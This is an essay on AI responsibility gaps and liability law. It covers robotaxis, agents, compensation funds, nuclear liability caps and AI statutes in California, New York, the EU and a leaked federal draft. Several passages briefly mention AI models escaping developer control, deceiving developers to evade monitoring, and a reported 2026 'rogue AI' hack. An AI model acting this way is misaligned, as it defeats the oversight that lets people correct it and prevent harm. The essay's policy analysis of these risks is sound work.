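Suppose a recommender keeps a billion people up late and so raises each person's yearly risk of death by one in a million. That amounts to 1,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as Fleet A causes, or $10 billion of harm at $10 million a death. But no one can tell which deaths the recommender caused, and each user's share of the expected loss is $10, too little to justify a lawsuit. The firm could pay for several years of this harm, but nobody is in a position to claim the money. The same software ranks everyone's feed, so the harm has a single cause, which the company could change in an afternoon. Researchers could also measure the effect by altering the feed for some users, if the company allowed it. Legislators should not ignore a harm this serious, because it remains correctable only while somebody is measuring it and has the power to make the company change.

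Robotaxis can go from small gaps to catastrophic ones when one faulty update reaches every car. Suppose a company updates 10,000 cars overnight, and each then has a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone before operators can halt the fleet. About 1,000 people die and the company owes $10 billion, which it can pay. With a million cars, about 100,000 people would die, as many as in System B's disaster, although the cars do the same job with the same software. If the company had first updated 100 cars and waited a day, the expected toll would have been about 10 deaths. Years of crash data cannot rule out such a failure, because they come from earlier versions of the software. A regulator could reasonably accept a culpability gap for single crashes while forbidding companies to update every car at once.

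A tool that designs pathogens may be narrower than a robotaxi, since it might only suggest changes to a virus's genome. Its operator can switch it off at any time, but that doesn't help once someone has copied a design or the virus has begun to spread. People therefore need to be able to stop the harm as well as the system. Often there would be no culpability gap, because whoever released the virus on purpose would be to blame. Weil thinks a company that openly released a model could also plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon. But neither the terrorists nor the company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A culpability gap might open if a careful vaccine researcher followed the tool's suggestion and nobody could have recognised the danger, but the need for prevention would be the same.

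A general agent confined to booking travel is at the other extreme. The underlying model could also write software or trade shares, but the company gives it access only to airline and hotel websites and a payment card with a $2,000 limit for each customer. If a flaw made it waste the full amount for a million customers on the same day, they would lose $2 billion, which a firm worth $50 billion could refund.

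So a narrow system can have very high stakes and a general agent fairly low ones. But an assessment of a general agent can become outdated sooner, since one more password might let the travel-booking agent manage a company's accounts, while a robotaxi would need a complete redesign to do the same. A card that declines large payments is a better safeguard than an instruction to book only travel, because the card works even if the agent ignores the instruction. Anyone who accepts a responsibility gap for such an agent should accept it only under such limits, and reconsider when the company raises them.

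### When small gaps add up

These lines apply to one system at a time, but a society might accept only small gaps and still lose control of the machines it relies on. Whether it does depends on what accumulates across systems. If 1,000 companies each ran a fleet like Fleet A, the fleets would kill 100,000 people every year. That would be dreadful unless human drivers would have killed even more. But each company could pay its $1 billion, and governments could still stop the deaths by withdrawing the permits one at a time.

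Sometimes organisations gradually lose the ability to stop using AI agents. Suppose 500 hospitals, banks and power companies each give an agent one kind of decision, such as ordering medicines, approving loans or scheduling repairs. At first, each organisation could take the work back within a week. Ten years later, the people who knew how to do it have retired, and each agent's decisions depend on the others'. Nobody can now switch off all the agents without interrupting the supply of medicine, even though no single step turned a small gap into a catastrophic one. Jonas warned of this pattern, in which the effects of technology accumulate until later generations face a situation quite unlike the one in which the first decisions seemed harmless.

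The mistake resembles that of the dieter in another of Edgington's examples, who does not care about the difference that one chocolate makes. That attitude is reasonable for a single chocolate, but it ruins the diet if the dieter applies it to every chocolate in the box. Regulators make the same mistake if they examine only the latest agent. They could also examine all the agents together, for instance by checking how many essential services could run for a week without their agents.

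They would also need to know how many of those agents use the same model. If each of the 500 has a 1 in 100 chance of failing this year and they fail independently, about five will fail. If they all share one model and one flaw, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 500 fail together.

This worry does not depend on the normalization argument. People could judge every agent on its merits, without growing more tolerant, and still become dependent on agents. The worry also depends less on responsibility gaps than it first seems. A hospital that compensated every patient harmed by its agent's mistakes would still lose its experienced staff if it stopped needing them. Closing the compensation gap would slow this down mainly by making some agents more expensive than the people they replace.

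## How a limit could be written into law

A legislature might want to excuse the maker of a well-tested robotaxi but not the maker of an agent that nobody can control. The statute would have to draw that distinction in a way that survives lobbying, software updates and later legislators who have forgotten the reason for it. Several legal tools can leave a culpability gap open while still compensating victims or preserving duties to prevent harm, but they guard against some of the slippery slopes Volokh describes much better than others.

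### Paying victims without finding a culprit

In the early 1980s, American parents sued manufacturers over injuries they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine. Some manufacturers left the market, and shortages followed. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A family files its claim against the government instead of the manufacturer. An official table lists known injuries for each vaccine and how soon the first symptoms should appear. If a child's injury fits the table, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government can show another cause. The family does not have to prove carelessness, and a small tax on each dose pays for the awards.

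A similar fund for robotaxis could presume that a car caused any injury to a pedestrian it touched. A table for agents with payment accounts might list any payment an agent makes after its owner tells it to stop, so the owner would not have to work out how the software failed.

A compensation fund would close most of the compensation gap, which helps against two of the slippery slopes. If somebody pays for each injury a machine causes, people are less likely to learn that nobody answers for such injuries. If developers of other machines then demand equal treatment, they would have to pay into a fund too. But the fund does nothing about the slope created by lowered costs, since the next industry could join it.

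The vaccine programme also has weaknesses that a fund for AI could share. Manufacturers pay the same tax whatever their safety record, so the tax gives them no reason to improve. That matters less for vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration must license them before they are sold. The 1986 act compensates families, but it also gives manufacturers partial immunity from lawsuits. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed its vaccine more safely.

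In 2005 Congress went further for emergencies, in a law that later covered COVID-19 vaccines. It protects manufacturers from almost every lawsuit except one for wilful misconduct, and people have only a year to claim from its separate fund. Fear of a pandemic explains this law at least as well as the idea that one exemption led to a worse one. Congress had already made the government the defendant in lawsuits over a swine flu vaccine in 1976, ten years before it created the routine programme.

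Strict liability avoids the problem of a flat tax, since each firm pays for its own victims. It also creates no immunity that other industries could ask for. Its main weakness is that some firms can't pay the damages they owe, and a victim still has to identify the firm and prove that its machine caused the harm. A legislature could combine strict liability with a fund that pays victims quickly and then recovers the money from the firm. This would work well for Fleet A, but System B's firm would still be unable to pay $1 trillion.

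### Taking responsibility by declaration

Another way to keep harm from going unanswered is for someone to volunteer to answer for it. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for what an AI system did simply by saying so, much as they can permit something by consenting to it. Being answerable roughly means owing other people an account of what happened. Kiener rejects an earlier proposal by Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, under which a military commander must accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Under Kiener's proposal, people can also make themselves answerable after the harm has happened.

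A law could require every robotaxi company to name an executive who has publicly agreed to answer for its crashes. People would then see someone explain each crash, so they would not take from the law the attitude that nobody is responsible for what autonomous machines do. The requirement would also make agency laundering harder, because an executive who had agreed to answer for crashes could not easily blame the algorithm.

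But a declaration is easy to make. The company might have a junior employee sign the form, making that person a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. Or it might choose an executive who just reads out a prepared statement. In either case, the declaration would not pay the victim's medical bills.

It would be worse if the declaration were enough to make deployment acceptable. Lang and colleagues build on Kiener's work and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which a person must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong without being to blame. They conclude that hospitals may use diagnostic programs whose reasoning nobody can interpret once doctors, hospitals and developers have volunteered to share responsibility. They leave open whether this holds outside medicine. It would be a bad rule for general agents,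 because a company could justify releasing an uncontrollable one by promising to explain the damage afterwards. Britain's rule for self-driving cars is safer, because each car must pass the safety test and have a registered company with sound finances behind it.

### Permission with borders and an end date

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built to handle. For a robotaxi, this might be the surface streets of one city in weather without snow. A legislature could excuse the maker from blame for unforeseeable crashes inside the domain and apply the ordinary rules outside it.

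This mainly protects against people tolerating small changes, because the company has to ask whenever it wants to go further. It also weakens demands for equal treatment, because the exemption applies to tested conditions and not to autonomous machines as a class. California could bar Waymo from freeways without reconsidering whether it may drive on city streets, because the two were already separate.

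Tesla's Autopilot shows one way such a limit can fail. The Key Largo plaintiffs complained that drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work. A limit stated only in the manual does not prevent this, so the system has to be built not to operate outside its domain. The regulator may also approve many small extensions in a row. This would be less likely if it had to compare each application with the original domain instead of the most recent one. An agent's domain could be a list of permitted accounts, tools and amounts of money.

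An expiry date makes it harder for people to remember an exemption but forget its condition. Suppose a statute excuses robotaxi makers "because their cars injure fewer people than human drivers" and lapses after five years. Anyone who wants to renew it has to show that the reason still holds, and the exemption ends if legislators do nothing. An expiry date is weak against political power, though. An industry that has grown rich under the exemption can afford a large campaign in the fifth year, and legislators may hesitate to disrupt a service that millions of people use.

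### The bargain over nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act is the best American example of a legislature openly accepting a gap in liability for catastrophes. In 1957 companies did not want to build nuclear reactors because an accident could cost far more than any insurer would cover. Congress required large reactors to carry as much private insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million, and promised up to another $500 million of public money. It capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two, which left victims with a compensation gap for any losses above the cap.

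Later amendments replaced the public money with industry money. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator of a large reactor in the country owes up to about $160 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. After a serious accident, operators must also give up most of their usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Running a reactor also requires a federal licence.

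An AI company that cited Price-Anderson in support of a liability cap would therefore have to accept a licence, inspections and insurance as well. The act left a gap in compensation, but the licence and its inspections impose a duty to prevent accidents. In 1988 Congress made a similar bargain for companies that launch rockets and again required a licence and insurance, so the exemption spread to another industry along with its main conditions.

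The bargain still leaves large losses uncovered. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, which is well over $100 billion and several times what the American pool would supply. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the pool runs out, but it has not guaranteed that victims would receive any. The cap also means that operators, like System B's firm, never face the full cost of the worst accident.

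The original act was supposed to last ten years, until the industry was established. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs to the end of 2065. That is discouraging for anyone relying on an expiry date to end an exemption. But the renewals gave legislators chances to improve the terms, and in 1975 they began moving the cost from taxpayers to operators.

### How the statutes define a catastrophe

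Legislators have recently tried to specify in advance which AI harms count as catastrophic. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute that California passed for "frontier models", the largest general models. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

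The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definition. The governor signed amendments to the act on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The legislature had also voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendments lowered the threshold but dropped the ban.

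The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and that the harm could spread widely. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's definition sets no minimum number of victims. It covers gradual harm that the American definition leaves out, but companies will find it harder to tell when a risk qualifies.

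| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | General-purpose models, presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
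| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None based on risk | None based on risk, but a large developer needs a current disclosure statement | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The words "single incident" separate small gaps from catastrophic ones much as size and correlation do. They exclude Fleet A, whose deaths come one or two at a time, and would include System B if its model were large enough. But both American laws also require the model to be general and expensive to train. A specialised tool for designing pathogens or a million robotaxis with one faulty update could fall outside them. The training threshold is at least easy to check, and it spares small companies. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute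 that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Neither American law forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model. Large developers' main duty is to follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that they write and publish themselves. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A California Legislature analysis records that late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability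 provisions after industry lobbying.

New York's act gives victims no right to sue over violations. It also states that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A separate California rule would bar one such argument, that the AI's autonomy is to blame, which New York leaves to the courts.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California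 State Assembly notes that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. A company may therefore never have to report an escape that hurts nobody. Regulators most need to hear about these incidents because they can precede a disaster, as O-ring erosion on earlier NASA shuttle flights preceded the loss of *Challenger*.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's proposal would make companies pay for such escapes if they did at least some harm to someone who could sue. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when a company had merely been careless, so it could owe the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked. In the shuttle's case, a penalty would have followed every flight that returned with an eroded O-ring, so nobody could have mistaken those flights for successes.

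The Supreme Court has made this difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's drug trial example involves a multiple of 200. One reason for the limit is that defendants deserve fair notice of how severely a court might punish them, so a statute that published the formula in advance might help. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle, because the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit and may consider potential harm only to the plaintiff. Most of the people a catastrophe would have killed would not be plaintiffs.

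A state could avoid that problem by collecting the money itself as a fine. In Weil's example, where the expected loss is $2 billion, the fine would be 2,000 times California's current maximum, and the company would surely challenge it as excessive. The amount also depends on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the fine would fall to $200 million.

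High penalties also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal needs a reporting duty much wider than California's. The proposal is also hard to combine with a no-fault fund. If the fund compensated the 100 people in the drug trial and barred them from suing, no jury would hear how close the agent had come to a disaster. A legislature that wanted both would have to let victims take the fund's money and still sue for punitive damages.

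### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

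These thresholds mirror California's, where a possible harm of that size is a reason for a company to assess the risk and publish its findings. In the draft, it is the minimum the government must prove before it can act. The draft therefore uses a definition written for risk reporting to restrict bans, which is not the purpose that justified it.

The word "imminent" causes the most trouble. System B's yearly risk of a disaster works out to about 1 in 365,000 per day. A government lawyer could prove that and still lose, because the disaster is not imminent on any day before the leak. An uncontrollable agent that had behaved well so far might be just as hard to stop.

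*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises several other parts of the draft. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, which Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects would lead them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. California, by contrast, will allow only registered auditors to carry out certain AI audits from 2029, under a law signed in September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

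There is a serious argument for making the government go to court, because officials who can block a product on vague grounds can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Hashim himself thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of "a capricious executive branch", and he credits it with good provisions on company security and containment failures. But judicial review doesn't require an imminence test. A court could instead ask whether the developer has shown that it can reliably stop the model, which would put the burden of proof back where NASA originally had it.

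The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it would never allow the department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would then need another act of Congress. A rival bipartisan draft from June would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic has said it will rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

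### When an update crosses the line

Each of these laws needs a rule for how much a product can change before it must be reviewed again. California relies partly on a running total of computing power, which counts both the original training and any later training by the developer towards the threshold. If a model starts at 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations and each update adds 0.4 × 10²⁵, the third update brings the total to 10.2 × 10²⁵ and takes the model over the threshold. This is a good defence against the tolerance of small changes, because every update adds to the total.

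But many of the changes that turn a narrow product into a general agent need hardly any training. Suppose a robotaxi company uses another company's frontier model to add an assistant that chats with passengers about the route. The next update lets the assistant book restaurants, and the one after that gives it access to passengers' email and bank accounts. These updates add nothing to the running total of training compute. The robotaxi company did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer under California's law. The company that trained the model must publish a report on a "substantially modified" version, but it decides for itself what counts as substantial, and it may regard access to new accounts as the customer's responsibility.

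European guidelines have a similar gap. They treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as its new provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to a bank takes almost no computing power, so a company that does only this would not count as a new provider.

Checking each addition separately does not solve the problem. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe skills that each pass a safety review but break the rules when one agent combines them. They measure a party's contribution to a harm as

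P(harm given what happened) − P(harm if that party's relevant decisions were neutralised)

Suppose the assistant has a 2 percent chance each month of paying a fraudulent invoice that arrives by email, and no chance if it lacks either the email skill or the payment skill. Each skill's maker then contributes the full 2 percentage points of risk, although a test of either skill alone would have found none.

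Hu and colleagues hold a party responsible only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. They assign any remaining responsibility to institutions, such as regulators and certifiers, that had the authority and capacity to close the gap but did not. A gap therefore remains where no institution had that authority, as is roughly the case for the robotaxi assistant today.

A legislature could tie a product's exemption to what the product can do. A robotaxi's exemption, for example, would cover driving and a short list of other actions, such as changing the destination. If an update added payments or email, the exemption would lapse for the whole product until someone had tested the combination and shown that a stop command still worked. Companies would complain about delays to harmless features, and they might well be right about restaurant bookings. To address this, the regulator could exempt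 from this rule any feature whose worst failure the company can refund, and cap the total potential refunds across all such features so that many small losses do not add up to a large one.
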